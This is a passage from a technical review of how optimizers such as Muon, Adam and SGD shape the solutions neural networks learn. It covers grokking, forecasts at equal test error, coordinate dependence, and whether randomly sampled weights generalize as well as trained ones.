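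The damage in these collapses was in the output layer, which AdamW trains, so they don't show that Muon finds a more fragile algorithm. Janati and colleagues saved five Muon-trained networks just before and just after accuracy collapsed, then swapped parts between the two versions. With the old output layer and the new features from the layers below, the networks still got at least 91% of unseen problems right, but with the new output layer and the old features, they got between 1% and 67% right.

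The failed networks' features still contained the information needed to add. New linear output layers, fitted to those features using only training examples, recovered at least 98% accuracy on unseen problems. The same procedure recovered almost no accuracy from networks that had memorized the training set but not yet grokked, so this information had emerged during training.

The collapse was sudden because the average feature vector had grown to a length of more than 10,000. A small change in the output layer then shifted the class scores by large amounts that were the same for every input. This shift alone reproduced each failure to within 0.33 percentage points.

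The rounding error behind slingshots contributes to this growth. When Janati and colleagues switched to an accurately computed loss at step 6,000, none of the five runs collapsed by step 100,000, but all five collapsed when they instead kept the standard loss and cut Muon's learning rate to a tenth. Rounding isn't the only cause, because in networks with RMS normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size, all four new runs collapsed despite the accurate loss. In those runs, AdamW's updates to the embeddings caused the damage, and new output layers recovered between 3% and 94% accuracy. The collapses are poor evidence that the algorithm is fragile, at least in the networks without normalization.

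### Evidence from weights and frequencies

Wang also claims that Muon reaches a different solution, based on two measurements. When the networks grokked, the largest singular value of their weights was 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. AdamW's embeddings also concentrated on fewer frequencies, with an inverse participation ratio of 0.085, compared with 0.022 for Muon. This ratio is usually the sum of the squares of each frequency's share of the total power, so n equally strong frequencies give 1/n. The values correspond to about 12 equally strong frequencies with AdamW and 45 with Muon, out of 48 for p = 97.

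The smaller singular value follows largely from the update rule. The singular values of an orthogonalized step are close to 1, so 1,744 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 can't raise any singular value by much more than 2. A sign-descent step on a 128-by-128 matrix can have a singular value as large as 128. Muon's weights would therefore tend to stay smaller even if both networks learned the same algorithm.

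The embeddings are harder to interpret. Since AdamW trained them in every run, Muon could affect them only indirectly. They start out random, with power spread over all frequencies, so a nearly uniform spectrum might just mean that they had hardly changed. To rule this out, Wang divided the length of the change in the embeddings by their starting length. This ratio was between 0.994 and 0.998 for every optimizer, which Wang takes as proof that training rewrote the embeddings.

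This control doesn't work, because embeddings that shrank almost to zero would give the same result. If weight decay reduced every entry to 0.6% of its starting value, the relative change would be 0.994, the same value as for Muon, and the random pattern would be intact. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, decay alone would do this in about 5,100 steps. Completely new embeddings of the original length would typically give a relative change of about 1.41. The final length of the embeddings would help distinguish these cases, but Wang doesn't report it.

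A network could use a circuit with few frequencies even if its embedding were random. In a 128-dimensional space, 97 random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so the next weight matrix can extract the cosine and sine for any one frequency and discard the rest. Researchers therefore have to examine the layers after the embedding to find out which frequencies the network uses.

Janati and colleagues did this by analyzing the features that enter the output layer for all 12,769 possible inputs. They split the features into wave patterns over the two numbers a and b. Some of these patterns depend only on the sum a + b. The table gives the effective number of patterns, which gives strong patterns more weight than weak ones, and the share of power in patterns that depend only on the sum.

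| Optimizer | Effective number of patterns | Share that depends only on a + b |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5 | 91% |
| Muon | 326 | 28% |
| Muon without normalization and orthogonalization | 4 | 67% |

A separate study with five seeds found the same contrast, with averages of 4.4 for AdamW and 386 for Muon. The spread also includes patterns that are relevant to the answer. When the researchers kept only the strongest frequencies of the sum, AdamW's networks needed two to four of them to reach 95% accuracy, while Muon's needed three to seventeen. This is good evidence that Muon can change how a network encodes the task.

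High accuracy after filtering doesn't identify the algorithm, though, because some of that accuracy can come from the filter itself. Janati and colleagues show this with a lookup table that stores the right answers to the training problems and returns zero for all others, so it hasn't learned to add. The filter keeps only the patterns that depend on a + b, which is equivalent to averaging the output over all inputs with the same sum. On average, 34 training problems share each sum, so after filtering, each unseen problem gets its answer from the training problems with the same sum, and the table scores 100%. If the table's answers are weighted suitably, a single frequency is enough.

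Orthogonalization doesn't always spread the features across so many frequencies. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained a one-block transformer on addition modulo 113, using orthogonalized updates for the embeddings as well as the hidden matrices. When accuracy on unseen problems passed 50%, the features contained only 7 to 13 of the 56 frequencies. Their optimizer had no momentum, and their network normalized its features before the output layer, so the much wider spread in the other study probably depends on more than orthogonalization.

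### One algorithm across random seeds

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three transformers on addition modulo 53 and examined each network's core, a small set of directions in its activations that is sufficient for the task and without which accuracy falls to near chance. Schiffman found the linear map inside each core that corresponds to adding 1. After grokking, this map consisted of rotations in all three networks, as the clock algorithm predicts, but the networks differed in which rotations they used. The shared structure might seem to show that the optimizer doesn't matter.

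But Schiffman trained these networks with AdamW. The experiments varied the random seed, the weight decay and the modulus, but not the optimizer, so the convergence between networks doesn't show whether Muon would lead to the same algorithm.

They do show that the number of frequencies can change a great deal under one optimizer. When weight decay continued long after grokking, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, and the number of rotations approached its maximum of 26. When weight decay was switched off after grokking, the cores stayed compact. Weight decay favors more frequencies because spreading the computation across them makes the weights smaller. If a single frequency would need an amplitude of 1 to produce the right answer's lead, n frequencies contributing equally would need only 1/n each, so the sum of the squared amplitudes would fall from 1 to 1/n.

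A difference in frequency count could therefore come from weight decay or training time. Weight decay could have affected the comparison by Janati and colleagues, who used 3 with AdamW, but 0.1 for Muon's hidden matrices and 1 for the other parameters. A simple tendency for stronger decay to produce more frequencies wouldn't explain their result, though, because AdamW had the stronger decay and used fewer frequencies. The two studies also count frequencies differently. Schiffman counts every rotation, however weak, while Janati and colleagues report an effective number, to which weak patterns add little.

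### What would show a different algorithm

For a convincing test, researchers would train networks with AdamW and Muon from the same starting weights and on the same problems, computing the loss accurately. They would tune the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer. To separate the effect of orthogonalization from that of step length, they could add a third optimizer whose steps are as long as Muon's but keep the relative sizes of the gradient's singular values.

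Researchers would also have to compare the networks at the same stage of learning, which training loss doesn't reliably indicate. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 small ReLU networks on addition modulo 31, using orthogonalized updates for the hidden layer. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, training loss varied by less than 8% and every training answer stayed correct, but accuracy on unseen problems rose from zero to above 90%. Over the same period, the share of feature power that depended only on the sum rose from 2% to 12%.

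The same runs show why the time of grokking is an imperfect measure of when a network learns its features. A new output layer, fitted to the training examples, reached 90% accuracy on unseen problems by update 6,500. The network's own output layer took until somewhere between updates 9,600 and 11,700. An optimizer could therefore make a network grok sooner by training its output layer faster. The main experiments didn't include AdamW, but in a variant with deeper networks, ordinary gradient steps of fixed length also led to generalization, so generalization didn't require orthogonalization. Training loss kept falling in those runs, which suggests that the flat loss depended on the optimizer.

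The next step would be to intervene on the networks' activations. If a network uses the clock algorithm, rotating its representation of a by 2πk/p at every frequency k that it uses should increase the answer by 1, whereas a lookup table has no such rotation to manipulate.

Researchers could also distinguish multiplying from averaging by removing all but one frequency. The midpoint of two nearly opposite points on a circle is close to the centre, so an averaging network would get almost no signal from those pairs of numbers. It should fail mainly on them, while a multiplying network's errors should not be concentrated there.

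If networks trained with Muon and AdamW responded alike, apart from the number of frequencies involved, the optimizer would have changed only the encoding. It would have changed the algorithm if one optimizer consistently led to averaging and the other to multiplying. Random seeds also affect what a network learns, so the difference between optimizers would have to be larger than the variation between seeds. Wang's embedding comparison used four seeds, and the largest comparison by Janati and colleagues used five. Those are enough seeds to detect a large difference in spread, but too few to estimate how often each optimizer leads to each algorithm.

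## What still differs when tuned optimizers reach the same error

Outside exact tasks such as modular addition, two networks with the same test error can give different outputs for individual inputs. Researchers have disputed since 2017 whether the optimizer changes test error. Careful tuning can remove much of the difference in error between optimizers, but the networks can still make different forecasts, forget different amounts and represent their inputs differently.

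### The dispute over adaptive optimizers

In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues reported that Adam and other adaptive optimizers generalized worse than SGD on several deep networks, even when they fitted the training data better. They also constructed a classification problem on which gradient descent makes no test errors but Adam misclassifies almost half of the test examples.

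The following example has the same outcome. A training set has 51 examples with label 1 and 49 with label −1. The first feature equals the label, and the second and third are always 1. Each positive example also has one feature that is 1 for that example and 0 for all others, and each negative example has five such features. A linear model starts from zero weights and minimizes the squared error.

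Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, and it fits the training data perfectly when every weight is 1/4 or −1/4. A new example has private features that were absent from training, so only the first three weights affect its score. A new positive example scores 3/4, and a new negative one scores −1/4 + 2/4 = 1/4. The model therefore labels everything positive and is wrong about 49% of the time. Full-batch Adam with negligible ε does the same. Gradient descent gives the first feature a weight of 0.97 and the next two about 0.01 each, because the positive and negative examples' contributions to those two weights nearly cancel. New positive examples score 0.99 and new negative ones score −0.95, so the model classifies them all correctly.

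Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, replied that such rankings depend heavily on which settings researchers try. In their experiments, the popular adaptive optimizers never did worse than momentum or gradient descent. They argue that this must hold with enough tuning, because Adam behaves like momentum when ε is far larger than the gradients. For example, with ε and the learning rate both at 1,000 and β₁ = 0.9, Adam takes almost the same steps as momentum with μ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, apart from the bias correction early on, but researchers who keep ε at 10⁻⁸ won't find this setting.

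The two papers are compatible. With ε at 1,000, Adam would also solve the example above. Choi and colleagues show that a tuned Adam can match momentum's accuracy, but one way it can do so is by behaving like momentum. Their result doesn't imply that Adam at its usual settings finds the same solutions as momentum.

SGD trains language models poorly, so the more relevant comparison for them is between AdamW and matrix methods such as Muon. The same questions about tuning apply. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) cites general benchmarks by Schmidt and colleagues (2021) and Dahl and colleagues (2023) for the view that a well-tuned Adam is hard to beat at equal budgets.

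### What a fair comparison has to match

A longer tuning search finds better results, partly by luck. If runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of 50 will on average beat the best of five by about half a point. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark suite for optimizers, therefore recommends giving every method the same computational budget for tuning. This is especially important when the methods have different numbers of settings. Trying every combination of five values per setting takes 25 runs for momentum, which has two settings (learning rate and μ), but 625 for Adam, which has four (learning rate, β₁, β₂ and ε).

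Adam can remain far from its best setting when every optimizer gets the same tuning budget, whereas the argument by Choi and colleagues assumes unlimited tuning. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) proposes including the amount of tuning in the comparison, which is more useful to someone who has to train a model on a fixed budget. A wide search makes more sense for someone who wants to know which solutions an optimizer can reach.

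Two optimizers with the same weight decay coefficient λ can still shrink the weights at different rates. With decoupled decay, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If λ = 0.0005, this fraction is 0.00005 at a learning rate of 0.1, which is common for SGD, but a hundred times smaller at 0.001, which is common for Adam. Researchers therefore have to tune λ separately for each optimizer. They also have to choose the batch size carefully, because it changes the gradient noise and can change which margin Adam favours.

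The stopping rule matters because optimizers differ in speed and the loss often drops quickly during learning-rate decay. One remedy is to compare networks at the same training loss, as *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does with a version of Adam that divides by v raised to an adjustable power p. Setting p to 0 gives something close to momentum, and setting it to 1/2 gives something close to Adam. Matching the training loss removed most of the effect of the learning rate, but changing p still changed how the updates were distributed among the weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a larger p reduced the loss on most examples but could increase it on the hardest ones.

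### Same error, different forecasts

*Same Error, Different Function* is the most direct comparison of optimizers at nearly equal test error. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues trained networks to forecast how much a stock's price would fluctuate the next day, given its volatility over the previous 100 days. The data covered S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2024, with 564,795 observations held out for testing. They trained each of four architectures (fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer) with SGD, Adam and Muon, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every combination.

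Average test error over 13 runs per combination ranged from 0.575 to 0.591, as a fraction of the target's variance. A linear model with hand-designed averages had a lower error than all of the networks, at 0.567. Only seven of the 66 pairs of combinations showed a statistically significant difference in average error. The other 59 pairs may still differ, because some combinations varied a lot between runs. A stricter test confirmed that errors were within 0.005 of each other for 31 of the 66 pairs.

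The researchers compared the functions two networks had learned by taking the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts on the test set. They then retrained each combination from three starting points, giving every optimizer the same starting weights and data order. The table shows some of the results, in the same units as the typical forecast error of 0.627. The last column takes whichever of the two optimizers varied more and gives the average distance between its runs from different starting weights.

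| Architecture and optimizers | Difference in error | Distance between forecasts | Distance between runs of one optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD and Adam | 0.00002 | 0.059 | 0.018 |
| Fully connected, Adam and Muon | 0.0015 | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| Convolutional, Adam and Muon | 0.0038 | 0.079 | 0.044 |
| Recurrent, Adam and Muon | 0.0035 | 0.082 | 0.062 |
| Transformer, SGD and Adam | 0.0005 | 0.053 | 0.031 |
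| Transformer, Adam and Muon | 0.0003 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer changed the forecasts at least 1.3 times as much as changing the starting weights did. The exception was the comparison of Adam and Muon on the transformer. The forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical error, while error sizes differed by less than 0.7% of that typical error.

However, the baseline in the last column is low because those runs all used the same data order. In the original 13 runs, where both the starting weights and the data order varied, fully connected networks trained with SGD differed from each other by 0.075 on average, more than the 0.059 between SGD and Adam in the table. Only four of the 12 optimizer differences were clearly larger than the variation between ordinary runs of the more variable optimizer, which is the stricter comparison.

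The experiment also compares whole training recipes, not just update rules. Each optimizer had its own learning rate and weight decay, and the convolutional network trained for seven passes through the data with SGD but 50 with Adam and Muon. Some networks were still changing when training stopped. When the researchers continued training a fully connected network with SGD at a tenth of the learning rate, its sharpness rose from about 29 to 85 and the loss kept falling. Some of the differences may therefore come from when training stopped under each recipe.

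Small differences in forecasts can still matter to someone who acts on them. Recurrent networks trained with Muon relied more on volatility from the middle of the 100-day window, while those trained with Adam relied more on recent days. The researchers used the forecasts to build portfolios of the stocks with the highest predicted volatility. The portfolios from two fully connected networks had almost the same return relative to risk before trading costs, but 16.3% of one portfolio was replaced each day, compared with 10.5% of the other. That calculation included years from the training data.

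### Forgetting and representation rank

Two networks that do equally well on one task can also differ in how much of it they retain after learning another. Pascanu and colleagues expected this to depend on whether the optimizer's preconditioner is diagonal. Gradient descent and Adam, whose preconditioners are diagonal, adjust each weight without accounting for simultaneous changes in the others. For example, if the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² and both weights are zero, raising either weight to 1 removes the error, but raising both to 1 makes the sum 2 and the error as large as before. A non-diagonal preconditioner can take this interaction into account.

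Pascanu and colleagues argue that repeated overshooting and correction spreads a network's representation over more directions than the task needs, which makes later tasks more likely to interfere with it. They tested this with Shampoo, which multiplies a weight matrix's gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits under three shufflings of the pixels, one after another. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately, started all three from the same weights, and stopped training on each task according to its test error.

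After the network had learned all three tasks, Shampoo had the best accuracy across them, averaged over ten seeds. Early stopping had already selected a good result on each task as the network learned it, so Pascanu and colleagues attribute the advantage to less forgetting. Shampoo's representation also had the lowest effective rank. In a second experiment, a network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, even with a lower learning rate. It still recognized some of the earlier digits when trained with Shampoo, and its features for different digits overlapped less.

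These small tests, which Pascanu and colleagues liken to thought experiments, show that forgetting can depend on the optimizer. They give weaker evidence that compact representations are the reason. Muon's preconditioner is also non-diagonal, and Shampoo without its accumulated history takes the same step as Muon. But Muon usually produces higher-rank representations than Adam, as in the image and arithmetic experiments in earlier sections, so a non-diagonal preconditioner doesn't generally lead to compact representations.

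The same pattern appears in networks with built-in geometric symmetry. An equivariant network's output changes in a matching way when its input is rotated or reordered, so it doesn't have to learn the symmetry from data. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026, ICML workshop) compared Adam and Muon on classifying three-dimensional shapes into 40 categories. The networks included EGNN, which respects rotations of the shape, and PointNet and DGCNN, which respect only reorderings of its points.

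| Network | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, Muon | Sharpness, Adam | Sharpness, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.9% | 82.1% | 27 | 129 |
| PointNet | 84.5% | 87.2% | 33 | 714 |
| DGCNN | 87.1% | 89.1% | 12 | 136 |

Muon's networks were more accurate despite being at much sharper points, which is further evidence against a simple link between flatness and generalization. Their weights and representations also had higher rank. In EGNN's last layer, the effective rank was about twice as high as with Adam.

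Stupariu and Manolache tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each optimizer, but the accuracies still differed. The higher rank could therefore be a cause of better learning, a result of it, or neither. Muon's advantage also depended on the task. It was better at predicting nine of 12 properties of small molecules, often by less than the variation between runs, and it was worse than Adam on one of two further molecular datasets. *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (2026) cites a comparison by Harari and colleagues on models of the forces between atoms, where the gains also depended on the architecture and the optimizer.

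### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

Adam gives each weight its own step size, so its path, unlike gradient descent's, depends on which quantities are treated as the individual weights. In the two-weight problem from the first section, where any weights with 2a + b = 5 fit the data, gradient descent ends at (2, 1) and sign descent ends at (5/3, 5/3).

If the axes of the same plane are turned by 45 degrees, the direction of the first step, (2, 1), becomes (0.71, 2.12). Gradient descent moves along this direction, and converting the step back to the original coordinates gives (2, 1) again, so its path is unchanged. Sign descent moves equally far along both new axes, which in the original coordinates is a step of (1.41, 0) that changes only a. Training with sign descent now ends at (2.5, 0), and the prediction for the input (0, 1) falls from 5/3 to 0. This difference comes only from the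 optimizer's coordinates, because the loss at every point of the plane is the same as before.

Rotating the coordinates can change Adam's path because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring before rotating gives a different result from squaring after. Adam's path is unaffected only by changes that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs.

Each weight in a linear model belongs to a measured feature, so the coordinates usually mean something, but inside a network they can be arbitrary. If two layers with no activation function between them multiply to W = UVᵀ, then rotating both factors by the same matrix Q gives (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UVᵀ, so the loss is the same for every Q. Singh proves that, among optimizers that use only the current gradient G, those that are also unaffected by the choice of Q are exactly the ones whose update has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is a matrix computed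 from GGᵀ. Gradient descent and Muon's orthogonalization have this form, but sign descent does not.

For an optimizer that takes the steepest step in some norm, it is enough to check that rotation leaves the norm unchanged. Rotation doesn't change singular values, so it leaves the spectral norm unchanged. But it can change the maximum norm. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which reduces the largest entry from 1 to 0.71.

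*Dead-Direction Conditioners* and other recent work build optimizers around such symmetries, but coordinate dependence isn't necessarily a flaw. Singh cites a 2025 result by Zhang and colleagues that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameters, so the usual coordinates seem to contain information that Adam can use. According to Singh, *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) also reports that rotating the data can reverse Adam's bias towards richer features.

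### Different solutions at the same training loss

Singh tested nine optimizers on recovering a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from random measurements. With only about 460 measurements for 1,600 entries, infinitely many matrices fitted the measurements. All nine optimizers reached a training loss below 10⁻⁷. The four that respect rotations (gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared denominator) came closer to the hidden matrix than the five that scale each coordinate separately or take its sign. But the groups were close, with a relative error of 0.313 for the worst run in the first group and 0.337 for the best run in the second. Singh also chose each learning rate by how well it recovered the matrix, which is possible only when the answer is known.

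A further experiment separated two effects of Adam's denominator by using the same denominator for every weight in a row of U or V. With this change, rotating the weights rotates Adam's updates in the same way, but step sizes can still differ between rows.

| Denominator | Error in the recovered matrix | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| One per weight (Adam) | 0.570 | 14.5 |
| One per row | 0.461 | 9.0 |
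| One for all weights | 0.201 | 5.4 |

Restoring the symmetry removed only about 30% of the difference in error between ordinary Adam and Adam with a single denominator. Singh attributes the rest to uneven step sizes, which let weak components grow early, much as in the linear networks discussed earlier. Preserving rotational symmetry doesn't guarantee a good solution. Another preconditioner that preserves it had an error of 0.61, while sign descent with momentum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decayed for long enough.

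On real data, the solutions differed more clearly, but it was less clear which was better. Singh used images that record many wavelengths at each pixel, hid some of the values, and trained the model to fill them in. At matched training loss, the matrices learned by Adam and gradient descent were hundreds to thousands of times as far apart as those from two gradient descent runs with different learning rates. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't close the gap, but Adam with one shared denominator ended far closer to gradient descent. With learning rates chosen from the training data alone, gradient descent predicted the hidden values better than Adam on the two main images. When each optimizer used its best rate, which one predicted better varied from image to image. These results are good evidence that the choice of optimizer affects which solution the model learns, but they don't show that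 one optimizer's solution is always better.

Attention layers in transformers have the same symmetry. An attention head compares tokens using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and rotating both together doesn't change that product. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47, with one copy's heads rotated at the start, so both copies initially computed the same function. They also saw the same data. The copies stayed equivalent under SGD, apart from rounding error, but under Adam they differed from the first step, and by the end the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

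That separation resembles the effect of changing the random seed, because random starting weights normally have no preferred direction and a rotated start is as likely as the original. It doesn't show on its own that Adam's solutions are different in kind. The rank of what the heads learned is better evidence of a systematic difference. The change in the query-key product had an average effective rank of 12.3 with SGD, 14.2 with the shared-denominator version of Adam, and 17.1 with ordinary Adam.

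### Outlier activations

Coordinate dependence may also explain why, in larger trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream have activations far larger than the rest. The residual stream is a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Rotating this list, together with all the matrices that read from it or write to it, leaves the model's function essentially unchanged, so no coordinate should be special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated several possible causes and provisionally concluded that Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate was responsible.

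The rotation argument makes this plausible. Gradient descent from random starting weights does not favour an axis over any other direction unless the architecture does, which can happen when a normalization layer has a separate gain for each coordinate. Adam treats the axes differently from other directions at every step. The outliers also cause a practical problem in quantized models, because a single large value widens the range that the few rounding levels must cover.

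Optimizers with non-diagonal preconditioners could be used to test the explanation, but Muon is an imperfect choice because Adam normally still trains the embeddings, which write to the residual stream, and the output layer, which reads from it. If outliers remained, Adam could still be the cause. Adam with one denominator shared by all weights would be a cleaner comparison, since it keeps an adaptive step size but has no preferred coordinates. In Singh's matrix experiment, though, it needed about eight times as many steps as ordinary Adam to fit the data, so the two models would have to be compared at equal loss.

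## Whether randomly sampled weights would generalize as well

The comparisons so far are all between gradient-based optimizers, so they can't reveal a benefit that all of these optimizers share. Guess and check uses no optimizer. It draws every weight at random, checks whether the resulting network fits the training data, and draws again if it doesn't. If the networks that pass this check generalize as well as trained ones, then good generalization comes mostly from the architecture and the data rather than the optimizer.

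According to the volume hypothesis from the first section, weights that generalize well fill most of the region of weight space that fits the data, so weights sampled at random from that region should generalize as well as trained ones.

Random sampling can favor some solutions over others, as the two-weight problem from the first section shows. Any weights with 2a + b = 5 fit its single example. Suppose we draw a and b uniformly between 0 and 5 and keep the draws that fit almost exactly. The kept values of b are spread evenly from 0 to 5, so 20% of them lie within 0.5 of either end, where the model relies mostly on one input. If we instead write a = u² and b = v² and draw u and v uniformly between 0 and 3, that share rises to 41%, because squaring moves many draws close to zero. The change comes from the architecture, since there is no optimizer. The "volume" of a kind of solution therefore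 depends on how we parameterize the model and sample its weights.

Guess and check is only practical for tiny datasets. If each guess assigns one of two labels to each example at random, fitting 16 examples takes about 65,000 tries and fitting 32 takes about 4 billion. With ten classes, fitting 16 examples would take about 10¹⁶ tries.

### The case that the optimizer is secondary

An early hint came from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, which describes training one image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two other methods. All 13 versions did far better on new images than a linear model did.

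In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared individual functions as well as average accuracy. They used SGD to train a fully connected network a million times to classify 10,000 handwritten digits as even or odd, stopping each run when training error reached zero. They then counted how often the network produced each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible labellings of 100 test images.

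They then estimated how often guess and check would produce the same labellings. In Bayesian terms, they were estimating the posterior distribution over functions, which is the distribution of functions that random weights compute, given that the weights fit the data. They couldn't sample it directly with 10,000 examples, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

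The two distributions were close. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. A few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both, and the two probabilities for each of these labellings were typically within a factor of ten of each other. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for Adam and three other adaptive optimizers, and for convolutional and recurrent networks on other data. They conclude that networks generalize mainly because random weights favour simple functions, and that the optimizer has a secondary effect.

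That effect can still matter in practice. When Mingard and colleagues trained the digit classifier with Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. The posterior may explain why a network gets about 2% of images wrong instead of 50%, but it doesn't explain the difference between 1% and 3%. Mingard and colleagues also distinguish between why networks generalize at all and how tuning improves them.

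The match was also much weaker when they randomized 20% of the training labels. Error rose to 13.4% with gradient training but only to 5.8% with the Gaussian process. The labellings that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's. The Gaussian process approximation could also miss effects that depend on feature learning, because the hidden layers of an infinitely wide network of this kind act as fixed random features.

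Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, ran guess and check, drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Their networks had more than 10,000 weights and learned to distinguish two classes of images from 2 to 32 examples. Such a network can fit the training data and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the networks found by guess and check had about the same test accuracy as those trained with SGD.

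This result holds only for networks with similar training loss, measured after rescaling the weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most successful guesses have a higher loss. Matching the loss is a fair way to test whether gradients help beyond lowering it. But the volume hypothesis is about typical solutions, so the relevant accuracies are those measured without matching the loss.

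They tried gradient-free searches, such as changing one weight at a time, on larger datasets. The networks these searches found also generalized about as well as those trained with SGD, but Chiang and colleagues say this isn't direct support for the volume hypothesis, because a search that moves step by step from a starting point can itself be biased toward certain solutions.

### A better-tuned SGD

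Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that Chiang and colleagues handicapped SGD with poor starting weights. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network doesn't change its predicted labels, so their scale doesn't affect guess and check, but it greatly affects SGD. In a five-layer network, drawing weights between −1 and 1 instead of between −0.2 and 0.2 makes the scores 5⁵ = 3,125 times as large. With scores that large, the gradients are almost zero once the network classifies its training examples correctly, and training practically stops.

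To test this, they trained 2,000 networks with each method to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training images. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while guess and check's stayed about the same.

Guess and check scored about 33 percentage points above chance without any optimizer, so the architecture and data clearly matter a lot. But properly initialized SGD made almost 80% fewer errors than guess and check, and that improvement is hard to call secondary.

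Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case, to about the level SGD usually reaches. If weights that generalize this well filled most of the region that fits the data, most of these networks would have reached that accuracy before the extra training.

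Peleg and Hein also criticize how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. Chiang and colleagues rescaled the loss by dividing each network's scores by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm can grow with width even when the layer has no greater effect on its input. For example, the norm of an identity matrix is 2 for four units and 10 for a hundred, even though the matrix leaves every input unchanged. At a fixed loss on this scale, guess and check seemed to improve with width, but it seemed to get worse when Peleg and Hein instead divided the scores by the steepest slope they found in the network's output on the data.

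Peleg and Hein relied on average accuracy because it needs no rescaling. Increasing width improved accuracy with SGD but made little difference with guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Increasing depth reduced accuracy with guess and check, and either reduced it or left it unchanged with SGD, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and all their comparisons between the two methods used at most 32 training examples.

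### Width and depth in theory

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that width and depth can have opposite effects on guess and check. They studied the previous section's problem of recovering a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. The learned matrix is a product of d layers of width k.

Suppose the hidden matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), and we know every entry except the 6. A method that finds a rank-one matrix will fill in 6, because the second row must be three times the first. In a two-layer model with random weights, each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms. As k grows, the entries approach independent Gaussian variables, so the three known entries give no information about the fourth. Guess and check then fills in a random number from a distribution centred on zero.

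The first theorem applies at any depth, to linear layers and to activations such as tanh. As the width k goes to infinity, randomly drawn weights that fit the measurements become no more likely to get the rest of the matrix right than weights drawn without looking at the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference between those probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from very small weights recovers the matrix in wide two-layer linear models, given suitable measurements, so gradient descent is provably better than guess and check for these models.

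In their second theorem, Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check generalizes better with depth, because a product of many random matrices is nearly rank one. If each layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as the others, ten layers would stretch it about 58 times as much. The theorem assumes linear layers, Gaussian weights scaled so that the product has norm 1, and a hidden matrix of rank one. Under these assumptions, the probability that a guess with low training loss has high error outside the training data falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth.

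This depth result depends on the hidden matrix having the structure that deep random products tend to have. The same tendency would probably hurt generalization if the hidden matrix had many equally strong directions. The width theorem keeps the required training loss fixed as the width grows, so guess and check might still generalize if that requirement became stricter as the width grew.

In experiments on five-by-five matrices with 15 measurements, guess and check generalized worse as width increased and better as depth increased, as predicted. Peleg and Hein's image classifiers showed neither effect, so the results for matrices don't carry over directly to other networks.

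### Counting solutions with more data

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, asked whether the amount of training data explains the conflicting results. They used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing photographs). Both have ten classes, so guess and check would almost never find weights that fit the training images. The researchers instead restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy.

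The algorithm starts by assuming that every combination is equally common, then takes a random walk through the weight settings:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new training and test accuracy.
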